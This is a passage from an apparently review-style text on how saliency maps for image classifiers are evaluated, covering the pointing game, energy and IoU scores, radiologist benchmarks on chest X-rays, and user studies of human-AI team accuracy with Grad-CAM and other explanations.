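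The difficult images are a much better test because a map that ignores the class does badly on them. If an image contains a dog and a bicycle that don't overlap, a map that peaks in the same place for both classes can hit at most one of them. The contrastive method scored 48.3% on difficult COCO images, against 19.4% for pointing at the centre, which is good evidence that its maps change with the class but weaker evidence that the network used the places where they peak.

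A pointing score from another field needs its own baseline. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a pointing accuracy of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images. On VOC, 0.91 would be about 20 points above the centre baseline. In a chest scan, the centre usually lies between the lungs and the lesions are mostly small, so a blind guess would presumably do very badly, and 0.91 is much more impressive as localisation.

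Even as a test of localisation, the game favours maps that concentrate on one part of an object. Zhang and colleagues also used each method to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs. Contrastive excitation backprop, which had won the pointing game, got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, compared with 38.7% for plain excitation backprop. The contrastive maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which is ideal for placing a single point but makes the object's edges hard to find.

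By 2019, the best-known methods had reached similar scores. Sagemüller and Verdier quote Fong and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, in which Grad-CAM scored 90.4% on VOC and 57.3% on COCO, extremal perturbation 88.9% and 56.5%, and RISE 86.4% and 54.7%. Differences this small are a poor basis for choosing a method to help people, especially as Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that pointing scores correlate only weakly with human-AI team accuracy.

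### Rejections, thresholds and map energy

Selvaraju and colleagues objected in 2016 that the game only tests maps for objects in the image. Their version computes a map for each of the classifier's five most likely classes. It rejects a class if the map's highest value is below a threshold, and rejecting a class that is absent from the image counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this version and contrastive excitation backprop 60.30%.

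With this change, a map's score depends on the classifier's mistakes. For example, a network might include "dog" among its five predictions because of a furry rug in an image with no dog. A faithful map for "dog" should highlight the rug, but it counts as a hit only if it is faint enough for the program to reject the class.

Another group of scores replaces the single point with a region. The researcher keeps every pixel above some threshold and compares the resulting region M with the marked region A. The usual measure is intersection over union:

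IoU = area of (M ∩ A) / area of (M ∪ A)

The overlap score is 1 if the map's highlighted region and the object's region coincide, and 0 if they don't overlap. A map has to cover the whole object to score well, and a faithful map won't do that if, for example, the network recognised a dog by its face.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map and needs no threshold. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, credit it to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*. If S(p) is the map's value at pixel p, with no negative values, the score is

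E = (sum of S(p) over pixels in A) / (sum of S(p) over all pixels)

Rao and colleagues' grid score is calculated the same way, with A as the correct quarter of the grid. Large boxes inflate E, since a uniform map puts 44% of its mass in a box that covers 44% of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore also report the lift, which is E divided by the share of the image that A covers and equals 1 for a uniform map.

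The saliency map below illustrates how far these scores can diverge. It has 25 cells whose values sum to 100, and the six cells in bold form the marked box.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **10** | **10** | **10** | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | **10** | **10** | **10** | 22 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

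The highest value, 22, lies just to the right of the box, so this map is a miss in the pointing game. The box holds 60 of the 100 units, so the energy score is 0.60. The box covers 6 of the 25 cells, or 24% of the image, which gives a lift of 0.60 / 0.24 = 2.5. With a tolerance of one cell, the map counts as a hit.

IoU depends on the threshold. At half the maximum (11), only the cell with 22 exceeds the threshold, and the IoU is 0. At 30% of the maximum (6.6), the six cells in the box also exceed it, and the IoU is 6/7, or 0.86. The opposite disagreement is just as easy to construct. An almost uniform map is a hit if its highest value is in the box, even though only about a quarter of its mass is there.

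The same thing happens with real maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scored their own method and eight others on 1,401 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, using one network for all of them. Five of the methods came out as follows, with all scores in per cent, the energy score as a median and IoU at half the maximum:

| Method | Pointing game | Energy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 94.7 | 78.3 | 26.1 |
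| HiResCAM | 91.4 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.0 | 71.2 | 37.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88.2 | 64.5 | 42.8 |
| LayerCAM | 84.8 | 60.9 | 39.8 |

Ranking the methods by IoU almost reverses the order. The boxes cover 44% of an image on average, so a diffuse map fills them better than a concentrated one. For objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM also has the best IoU. A researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could argue for several of these methods.

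### Map error and model error

A miss can mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the classifier relied on something outside the marked region. Zhang and colleagues met this problem in 2016, when their map for "sink" peaked on the faucet. They attributed the error to the network, which had probably learned to recognise one by the other because sinks and faucets usually appear together. If so, the map was a good explanation of a flawed classifier, but it still counted as a miss.

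Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, illustrate the problem with an extreme thought experiment. Radiographers put a small "L" or "R" on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. In the imagined dataset, every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" and every other X-ray has an "L", and a network detects fractures from the letter alone. One attribution method always highlights the letter, and another highlights bones at random. The random method scores higher in the pointing game because it sometimes highlights a fracture, while the method that shows exactly what the network used scores zero. Wienholt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which real networks partly relied on such letters to detect pneumonia and COVID-19.

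Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may have found a real case in 2026. Their network classified brain tumours on MRI scans with 97.9% accuracy, and they compared the maps with outlines of the tumours in 859 scans. The peak of their method's map fell inside the tumour in 75.1% of meningioma scans but only 23.6% of glioma scans. Gliomas covered 3.9% of the image on average and meningiomas 4.7%, so size does not explain the difference.

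They suggest the difference comes from the evidence the classifier uses. A meningioma has sharp edges and looks fairly uniform, so most of the evidence for it lies inside the outline. A glioma grows into the tissue around it, causes swelling and pushes other structures aside, and a classifier could learn to recognise all of these effects. A faithful map would then highlight tissue outside the outline and score lower.

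This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mostly by ruling out size. Blurred edges also make it harder for annotators to outline a glioma, so some of the misses could come from inaccurate outlines. A direct test would be to alter the swollen tissue and the tumour separately and compare how much each change lowers the glioma score.

Some misses on the same scans result from the map's coarse resolution, not from the evidence the network used. Pituitary tumours covered only 1.41% of the image. The network's deepest layer divides the image into 8 × 8 cells, so such a tumour occupies 0.0141 × 64 = 0.90 of a cell. After enlargement, a map from this layer always peaks at the centre of a cell, and the tumour may not contain a cell centre. Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of these tumours. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a layer with 30 × 30 cells to their own method, its hit rate on these tumours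 rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. They estimate that a target has to cover about four cells for the deepest layer alone to be adequate.

Hits also need careful interpretation. LayerCAM had the best pointing score of the eight older methods on the brain scans, at 30.7%. But when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the weights of the network's final classifying layer, LayerCAM's new maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the old ones. With that layer randomised, the network can't tell one tumour from another, so LayerCAM's peaks can't depend much on how the classifier distinguishes them. The peaks may still depend on features that the earlier layers learned, since randomising some of those layers as well reduced the correlation to about 0.55.

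Sagemüller and Verdier accept most of this but still defend the game. They grant that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. They also grant that the classifier limits how well any method can point. But they argue that high scores from existing methods indicate that the classifier relies to a significant degree on confined features of the real objects, and that it is then reasonable to expect a new method to score about as well.

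The defence works better for some datasets than for others. In their 2022 tests with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 57.1% on COCO and the centre scored 26.0%, a difference that would be hard to get without information from the network. On VOC, the centre scored 70.9%. How much a hit should count depends on how often an unfaithful map would also score one. The defence also concerns averages over many images, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular miss is an error in the map.

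Sagemüller and Verdier's results show how hard it is to act on a low score. Their method builds a path of masks that gradually replace the image with a blurred version, chosen to keep the classification the same for as long as possible or to change it as soon as possible. Its best variant scored 49.3% on COCO, below Grad-CAM. They remark that the low score might not be a deficiency, because the method could be more sensitive to unstable behaviour in the classifier. That could be true, but anyone whose method scores badly can say the same, and the pointing score can't be used to check whether they are right.

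A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In one variant of their method, smoothing tended to push the peak to the border of the image, and the variant scored 52.4% on the first 100 VOC images, far below the 71.4% scored by pointing at the centre. Suppressing the map near the borders raised the score to 76.4%. This probably removed a real artefact, but it would also have helped a method whose maps contained no information about the network, because photographers seldom put the main object at the border. Sagemüller and Verdier suspect that several researchers have used the pointing game to tune their methods' settings, and warn that the best-scoring settings may not be the best for attribution.

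### Chest X-rays and a radiologist benchmark

A pointing score of 60% may be poor or excellent, depending on how well people can do the same task. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, first posted in 2021, Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured how well radiologists do it. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. A radiologist's point or a saliency map's peak counts as a hit if it falls inside the first two radiologists' outline. The human hit rate therefore measures how well radiologists agree with one another.

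Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. All seven localised the findings significantly worse than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, and they used this pairing for the detailed comparison. Its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' in relative terms, and its IoU was 24.0% lower.

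The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's hit rate was 65.9% lower and its IoU 76.2% lower. Since the radiologists' hit rate was 0.85, Grad-CAM's must have been around 0.3. The test set had few lung lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap in hit rate runs from 35% to 92%.

The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, rests on more images and suggests that a good classifier doesn't guarantee a good pointing score. The classifier ranked an X-ray with a device above one without a device about 97% of the time, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists. Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163.

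Which reader did better sometimes depends on the measure. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), and its IoU for consolidation was more than twice theirs. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding. The boundaries of many findings are a matter of clinical discretion, and even the radiologists' best IoU was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Saporta and colleagues think the hit rate better captures whether two readers have the same thing in mind, and they recommend reporting both measures.

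Grad-CAM performed worst on findings that were small or had long or irregular shapes. Its 14 × 14 maps were stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell was roughly 140 pixels wide, much wider than a thin tube. Resolution may explain part of the gap, as it does for pituitary tumours. Grad-CAM's IoU tended to be higher when the classifier was more confident, but the correlation over all ten findings was modest, at 0.285.

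Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the classifier, the maps or both were at fault. They warn most strongly that someone might reject a sound classifier because of a bad map. They conclude that people shouldn't rely on saliency maps to judge whether a classifier uses the right part of the image.

Wienholt and colleagues reran the benchmark in 2026 with EfficientNetV2-S, which belongs to a newer, better-performing generation of networks, but the attribution methods still scored well below the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, the hit rate was 0.376 for Grad-CAM, 0.325 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.303 for Eigen-CAM, compared with 0.814 for the radiologists.

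They also built a classifier for which the cause of a miss is easier to identify. MedicalPatchNet cuts each X-ray into 64 square patches, and the same network scores each patch without access to the others. If zᵢ is the score of patch i for a finding, the score for the whole X-ray is the plain average

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64

which a fixed function then turns into a probability. The patch scores serve as the saliency map. Apart from any smoothing, this map is exact at the level of patches, because nothing else enters the prediction. MedicalPatchNet classified the ten findings about as well as the standard network.

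The hit rates for its maps, before any rescaling, are in the last column:

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM, standard network | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.389 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Widened centre of the chest | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
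| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
| Air around the lungs | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

A map that is exact by construction missed the marked region about half the time. Some misses come from the size of the patches, but in many the classifier's strongest evidence must have been outside the region radiologists outlined. The enlarged heart is probably the clearest example, with a hit rate of only 0.269 for MedicalPatchNet. Radiologists outline or point to the whole heart, whereas a classifier can judge its size from the edges. The marked region also depends on the instructions, and radiologists asked to mark the signs of enlargement might have marked the edges too.

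*MedicalPatchNet* presents hit rates of 0.485 against 0.376 as evidence of better interpretability in its abstract, but argues in its discussion that hit rates alone are inadequate for comparing explanations. The second position is right. The two hit rates also come from different classifiers, so they could differ because the classifiers use evidence from different places, even if both maps were equally faithful.

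The pointing game could not score the most useful maps in Wienholt and colleagues' study. Their classifiers wrongly detected a pneumothorax, or air around the lungs, in one X-ray, and all four kinds of map highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the networks had apparently learned to take the treatment as a sign of the disease. Because the patient had no pneumothorax, a radiologist had no region to outline for comparison with the maps.

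## Tasks that people and a classifier do together

A radiologist who saw the chest tube highlighted might have realised that the classifier was wrong. The usual measure of such benefits is human-AI team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person can see a model's output while deciding.

In the simplest task, a person accepts or rejects the label that a classifier has given an image. Accepting a correct label and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct decisions, so

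Team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of labels that are correct, a is the share of correct labels that people accept, and r is the share of wrong labels that they reject.

A map can raise this score without giving people any information about the classifier. Suppose a map only makes labels look more convincing, so people accept 5 percentage points more of both the correct and the wrong labels. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, team accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If it is right half the time, the same map does not change team accuracy. We therefore need to know a and r separately, and which images the researchers used.

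Team accuracy also means little on its own, because the classifier may account for most of it. Comparing the team with the classifier alone shows whether the person added anything. To find out what the attribution map added, researchers need one comparison group that sees the label and the classifier's confidence but no map, and another that sees a heatmap made without the classifier. Any picture that shows where the object is may help people look at it, so if this heatmap helps as much as the attribution map, the benefit doesn't come from information about the classifier.

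### Accepting or rejecting ResNet-34's labels

The lorikeet study, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2021, included all three comparisons. Of its 320 lay participants, 161 judged labels on ImageNet photographs and 159 judged labels on Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, ResNet-34's most likely label and the model's confidence in it, and answered yes or no when asked if the label was right. Before each question, they read a short definition of the category and saw three typical photographs of it.

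Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 30 to 35 people. One group saw nothing more. Two groups saw attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation. A fourth group saw salient-object maps from PoolNet, a network that highlights the most eye-catching object in a photograph and does not use ResNet-34. The last group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which are the training images of the predicted class whose features in ResNet-34's last convolutional layer are most similar to the photograph's. All three heatmap groups were told in the instructions that darker regions were more important to the classifier's decision, which was untrue of the salient-object maps.

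Nguyen and colleagues dropped three attribution methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP) after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The methods in the main study had therefore already passed a kind of visual inspection.

The researchers chose 450 photographs from each collection: 150 that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled and 150 adversarial images, which it had also mislabelled. These are the average accuracies on this controlled set in 2021, in per cent:

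| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. On Stanford Dogs, every group scored lower than that, and people shown extremal perturbation maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people shown no explanation.

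### A heatmap that ignores the classifier

The most important result for faithfulness is in the ImageNet column. People scored 72.1% with salient-object maps and 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and the differences among the three heatmap groups were not statistically significant. People's accuracy with Grad-CAM is therefore no evidence that its maps show what ResNet-34 relied on.

The result doesn't show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful either. ResNet-34 may well use the main object in most photographs, in which case a salient-object map would highlight what the classifier uses, but only by coincidence. The result also doesn't show that the two kinds of map are equally useful. The groups had 31 and 34 people, with standard deviations of about 8 points, so the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 4 points for Grad-CAM.

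On Stanford Dogs, the salient-object maps helped people reject wrong labels, but not by explaining the classifier's decisions. Participants who saw these maps rejected 46.2% of the wrong labels on natural photographs, compared with 39.5% for Grad-CAM and 32.5% for extremal perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the salient-object maps. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation often highlighted a dog's whole face, which looked persuasive even when the breed was wrong. The salient-object maps highlighted the whole body or something irrelevant, which made people suspicious. Participants who saw them also rejected more correct labels.

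### The results at natural frequencies

ResNet-34 is right much more often in practice than on the controlled set, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated team accuracy for ordinary photographs. They had divided the 300 natural photographs in each collection into six bins of 50. The easy bins held correct labels with at least 80% confidence and wrong labels with less than 30%. The hard bins held the reverse, and the medium bins held correct and wrong labels with confidence between 40% and 60%. The estimate is

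Σ R_b × Acc_b

where R_b is the share of ordinary photographs that belong in bin b and Acc_b is the team accuracy in that bin. The 2021 estimates below, in per cent, follow from the shares and accuracies that they published for each bin:

| | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, with a confidence threshold | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Person with label and confidence | 84.8 | 76.5 |
| Person with Grad-CAM | 88.8 | 79.8 |
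| Person with extremal perturbation | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| Person with salient-object map | 86.9 | 75.0 |
| Person with three nearest neighbours | 88.2 | 82.9 |

People working with the classifier did better than the classifier alone on ImageNet, especially when they had heatmaps. On Stanford Dogs, they did worse than the classifier alone unless they had nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge. About half of the ImageNet categories are man-made things, many of them familiar, but few lay people can tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog.

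However, the comparison with the classifier alone is biased against the classifier, because its scores of 80.8% and 81.1% cover all the photographs, while the six bins leave out about a fifth of them, those with confidence between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. On the photographs that belong in the bins, a rule that accepts every label with at least 60% confidence gets all the easy cases right and all the hard ones wrong, and rejects everything in the medium bins. With the published shares, the rule scores 84.5% on ImageNet and 83.9% on Stanford Dogs. People who saw only the label and confidence did about as well as the rule on ImageNet, and no group beat it on Stanford Dogs.

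Grad-CAM's lead of 4 points over showing no map on ImageNet also depends on very few decisions. Almost all of it, 3.9 points, comes from the easy bin with correct labels, which accounts for 68% of ordinary photographs. People accepted 98.0% of those labels with Grad-CAM (2 wrong rejections in 101 trials) and 92.2% without a map (8 in 103). Grad-CAM didn't help people catch errors. On the controlled natural photographs, they rejected 59.4% of the wrong labels with Grad-CAM and 60.8% without it.

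### Neighbours, experts and pointing scores

In a 2021 study, nearest neighbours were the only addition that helped people both accept more correct ImageNet labels and reject more wrong ones. People shown neighbours accepted 89.3% of the correct labels and rejected 63.3% of the wrong ones, compared with 85.6% and 60.8% for people shown no explanation. On the full controlled set, the group shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or salient-object maps. It also scored highest on the adversarial ImageNet photographs, at 75.1%.

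Neighbours help with the bee eater because three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks, whereas a heatmap over the bird doesn't show what a lorikeet looks like. Neighbours also helped people recognise correct labels when the photograph was unclear, such as when it showed only part of an animal. They failed to help when the true and predicted classes were nearly identical. Two breeds of corgi look much the same to a lay person, so three photographs of the wrong breed only make the label more believable. Among the misclassified images in ImageNet's medium bin that people with neighbours judged incorrectly, about 63% had debatable official labels, so some of these people may have been right.

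The neighbours' success has little to do with faithfulness. They do depend on ResNet-34, whose internal features are used to measure similarity, but people could use them simply as a better set of reference pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with their 11 machine learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0% on average, and the six who used neighbours scored 76.7%. Neighbours also did better in the lay study, but the expert groups are tiny, and scores in the Grad-CAM group varied a good deal (standard deviation 8.7 points). Lay participants had scored 72.6% with Grad-CAM, so knowing how it works did not obviously help the experts.

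They also tested whether maps with better localisation scores lead to better decisions. For the 150 correctly labelled natural photographs in each collection, they correlated each map's scores with team accuracy on that photograph. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for intersection over union. For Grad-CAM on Stanford Dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both collections, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

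In this 2021 analysis, only about two people judged each photograph with a given kind of map, so accuracy per photograph was very noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Because all the labels were correct, accuracy measured only how readily people accepted them, so the analysis can't show whether a map that points well helps people notice an error. It still shows that a good pointing score is no substitute for testing the map on people.

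### Belief in wrong predictions

Explanations often make people more likely to accept a label, whether or not it is right. In the 2021 dog study, half of the labels on natural photographs were wrong. People accepted 66.7% of all labels with no explanation, 73.3% with extremal perturbation and 73.4% with neighbours. Only the salient-object maps lowered the rate, to 62.7%.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this tendency with about 950 online workers, 50 for each combination of task and explanation. They removed the class names so that participants couldn't judge the label from their own knowledge. In the agreement task, participants saw one photograph and one explanation and rated how confident they were that the model's prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet,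 the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. At least for birds, people's belief hardly depended on whether the prediction was right, but this doesn't show that the maps caused the belief. People might already assume that a computer is usually right, and testing a group without explanations would have shown how strong that assumption was. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, with the labels hidden, its members would have had nothing to judge, so they compared the results with guessing instead.

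Their distinction task reduces participants' tendency to agree by showing them four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and asking which class is correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds in the 2021 study, participants chose the correct class 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

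Grad-CAM's maps may be faithful even though they failed to help people identify misclassified birds. When Kim and colleagues asked participants which class the model had predicted, a form of forward simulation, they were right in 53.6% of these cases. The maps therefore gave people some information about what the classifier preferred but almost none about which bird was in the photograph, as a faithful map of a mistaken classifier might. Team accuracy improves only when a map helps people find the right answer, so it can undervalue a faithful map.

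As in Nguyen's study, localisation scores didn't predict people's responses. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well Grad-CAM's maps fitted the marked objects. Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would need to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to choose it for a low-risk job such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

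### Judging whether a model is fit for use

People sometimes have to decide whether to trust a whole classifier, not just one of its labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's labels and attribution maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

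Some models were sound, but the researchers had deliberately trained one on wrong labels and reset the top-layer weights of another. A further test used breeds that the model had never learned. Testers rejected the models in all three conditions, but they mostly cited the models' wrong predictions and seldom mentioned the maps. For the model trained on wrong labels, the median ratings in 2020 were 1 with plain gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 1 with integrated gradients.

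The fourth fault was a spurious background, like the snow behind the wolves. The labels presumably revealed less in this case, and the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most testers said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model. The maps seem to have made testers doubtful without convincing them that anything was wrong.

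In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues checked whether attribution maps could reveal this kind of fault. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network reached 97% accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, which showed that it had learned to use the background. All the attribution methods they tested gave the background substantial weight. The human testers had judged a different model, one for dog breeds, but the two results together suggest that people can fail to act on a map that is broadly right, so users performing poorly is weak evidence that a map is unfaithful.

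Adebayo and colleagues warn that the reliance on labels may be specific to this task. Anyone can see that the label "beagle" doesn't fit a poodle, and testers who didn't know the subject might have paid more attention to the maps.

### A guessing game with follow-up questions

In the studies described so far, people make one judgement and move on. In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) used a cooperative game called ExAG, in which people can act on their doubts. The computer secretly picks one photograph from a set of similar ones, and the player must identify it by asking questions such as "How many people?" A neural network answers, often wrongly. The player starts with 10 points and loses one for each question.

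In the main experiment, 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five photographs each. Some players saw an attention map for each photograph, which shows how heavily the network weighted each region or object when it answered. They could then check which photograph's highlighted regions best matched the answer. Other players saw the network's answers to five related questions, and a third group saw both. Everyone except a control group alternated between blocks of games with and without explanations.

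In a 2019 study by Ray and colleagues, players won 71.5% of games with related answers and 64.5% without them. They won 66.7% with attention maps alone and 64.9% without them, which was not a significant difference. Related answers can expose a mistake directly. If one answer is that a photograph shows five people and another is that it shows an empty street, the player knows to distrust the network and ask something else.

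Explanations mattered most in games where most of the network's answers were wrong. In those games, players did significantly better if they had at least one good explanation. But explanations that independent raters considered wrong could severely reduce the win rate, apparently because they led players to doubt correct answers. The raters judged whether an explanation fitted the question, the answer and the photograph without knowing how the network had reached its answer, so their ratings measure plausibility.

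Ray and colleagues also let about 60 people in teams choose whether to give up two extra points for explanations. Teams won 47% of the games in which they requested at least one explanation and 28% of the others. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the teams chose when to request them. The players clearly wanted explanations, though. They requested them in 61% of games in the first half of the contest and 91% in the second.

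### Factory workers and radiologists

Since then, researchers have tested heatmaps on people doing their own jobs. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, report the clearest benefit. They asked factory workers at Siemens to inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the AI system's score from 0 to 100, and about half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Because the scores were identical, any difference between participants with and without heatmaps came from the heatmaps or from chance.

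The 2024 results below are in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal cases and the accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion.

| | Balanced accuracy | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 88.6 | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.3 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1 | 72.4 | 57.7 |
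| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 83.8 | 82.1 | 50.8 |

Both groups with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI system alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. With heatmaps, the factory workers more often followed the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, and they took no longer per image. The radiologists followed more correct predictions but also more wrong ones. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so their improvement came from fewer false alarms.

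The radiologists' result fits those of *HIVE* and the dog study. The factory result differs, probably because of the task. The workers had a picture of a faultless product next to the one they were inspecting, so if a heatmap marked a missing component, they could compare the pictures at that spot and tell in seconds whether it was missing. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points may still be unsure whether the shadow there is a lesion.

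*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites the radiologists' gain of 4.7 points to argue that maps can be valuable even if they don't replicate the model's reasoning. This view is reasonable, and it accepts that a map's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. The article also argues that maps can help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The factory results strongly support this claim, but the X-ray results barely do. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed 72.4% of correct predictions and 42.3% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. With heatmaps, the gap was 33 points.

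Senoner and colleagues didn't include a heatmap made without the AI system. A map from a different defect detector might have helped the factory workers just as much, so the experiment shows that the heatmaps were useful but not why.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) describes a case that suggests a map can help by directing attention. The AI system had correctly recognised Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a face photograph, and clinicians who saw explanations improved more on this case than those who saw only the prediction. An expert said the highlighting around the eyes drew attention to their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. Clinicians can see the slant and know what it means, so the highlighting could help them even if the network did not use the slant.

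### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly found smaller benefits or none. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 student and qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI system they used was right in only 12 of 21 cases. Participants made a diagnosis and could revise it after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the system's diagnosis and confidence. Average accuracy was 52.2% initially, 52.8% after the heatmap and 60.6% after the system's diagnosis. In cases with a fracture or other abnormality, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6%, and the system's diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%.

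The order in which participants saw the information may explain some of the harm. They saw the heatmap before the system's conclusion, so they couldn't tell whether the highlighted region was supposed to be evidence for or against a fracture.

Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, tested how well people and an AI system could judge whether a computer had correctly aligned an X-ray with a three-dimensional scan, which matters in image-guided surgery. The AI alone was right 76% of the time, and people alone were right 55% of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict were right 71% of the time, and those who also saw a Grad-CAM map and a statement of the AI's uncertainty were right 68% of the time. Participants trusted the system more when it came with explanations. There were only five participants, all from engineering,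 so the difference between 71% and 68% means little. The larger gap between the teams and the AI alone fits the results for dog breeds, since in both cases people weren't good enough at the task to know when to overrule the model.

Other recent gains are hard to attribute to the maps. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw saliency maps as well as concept-based explanations scored 81.7%, against 75% for those without maps, but the study was too small for the difference to be significant (p = 0.09). *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and that they read about 25% faster. They had already read every scan without the heatmaps, so familiarity could account for some of both improvements.

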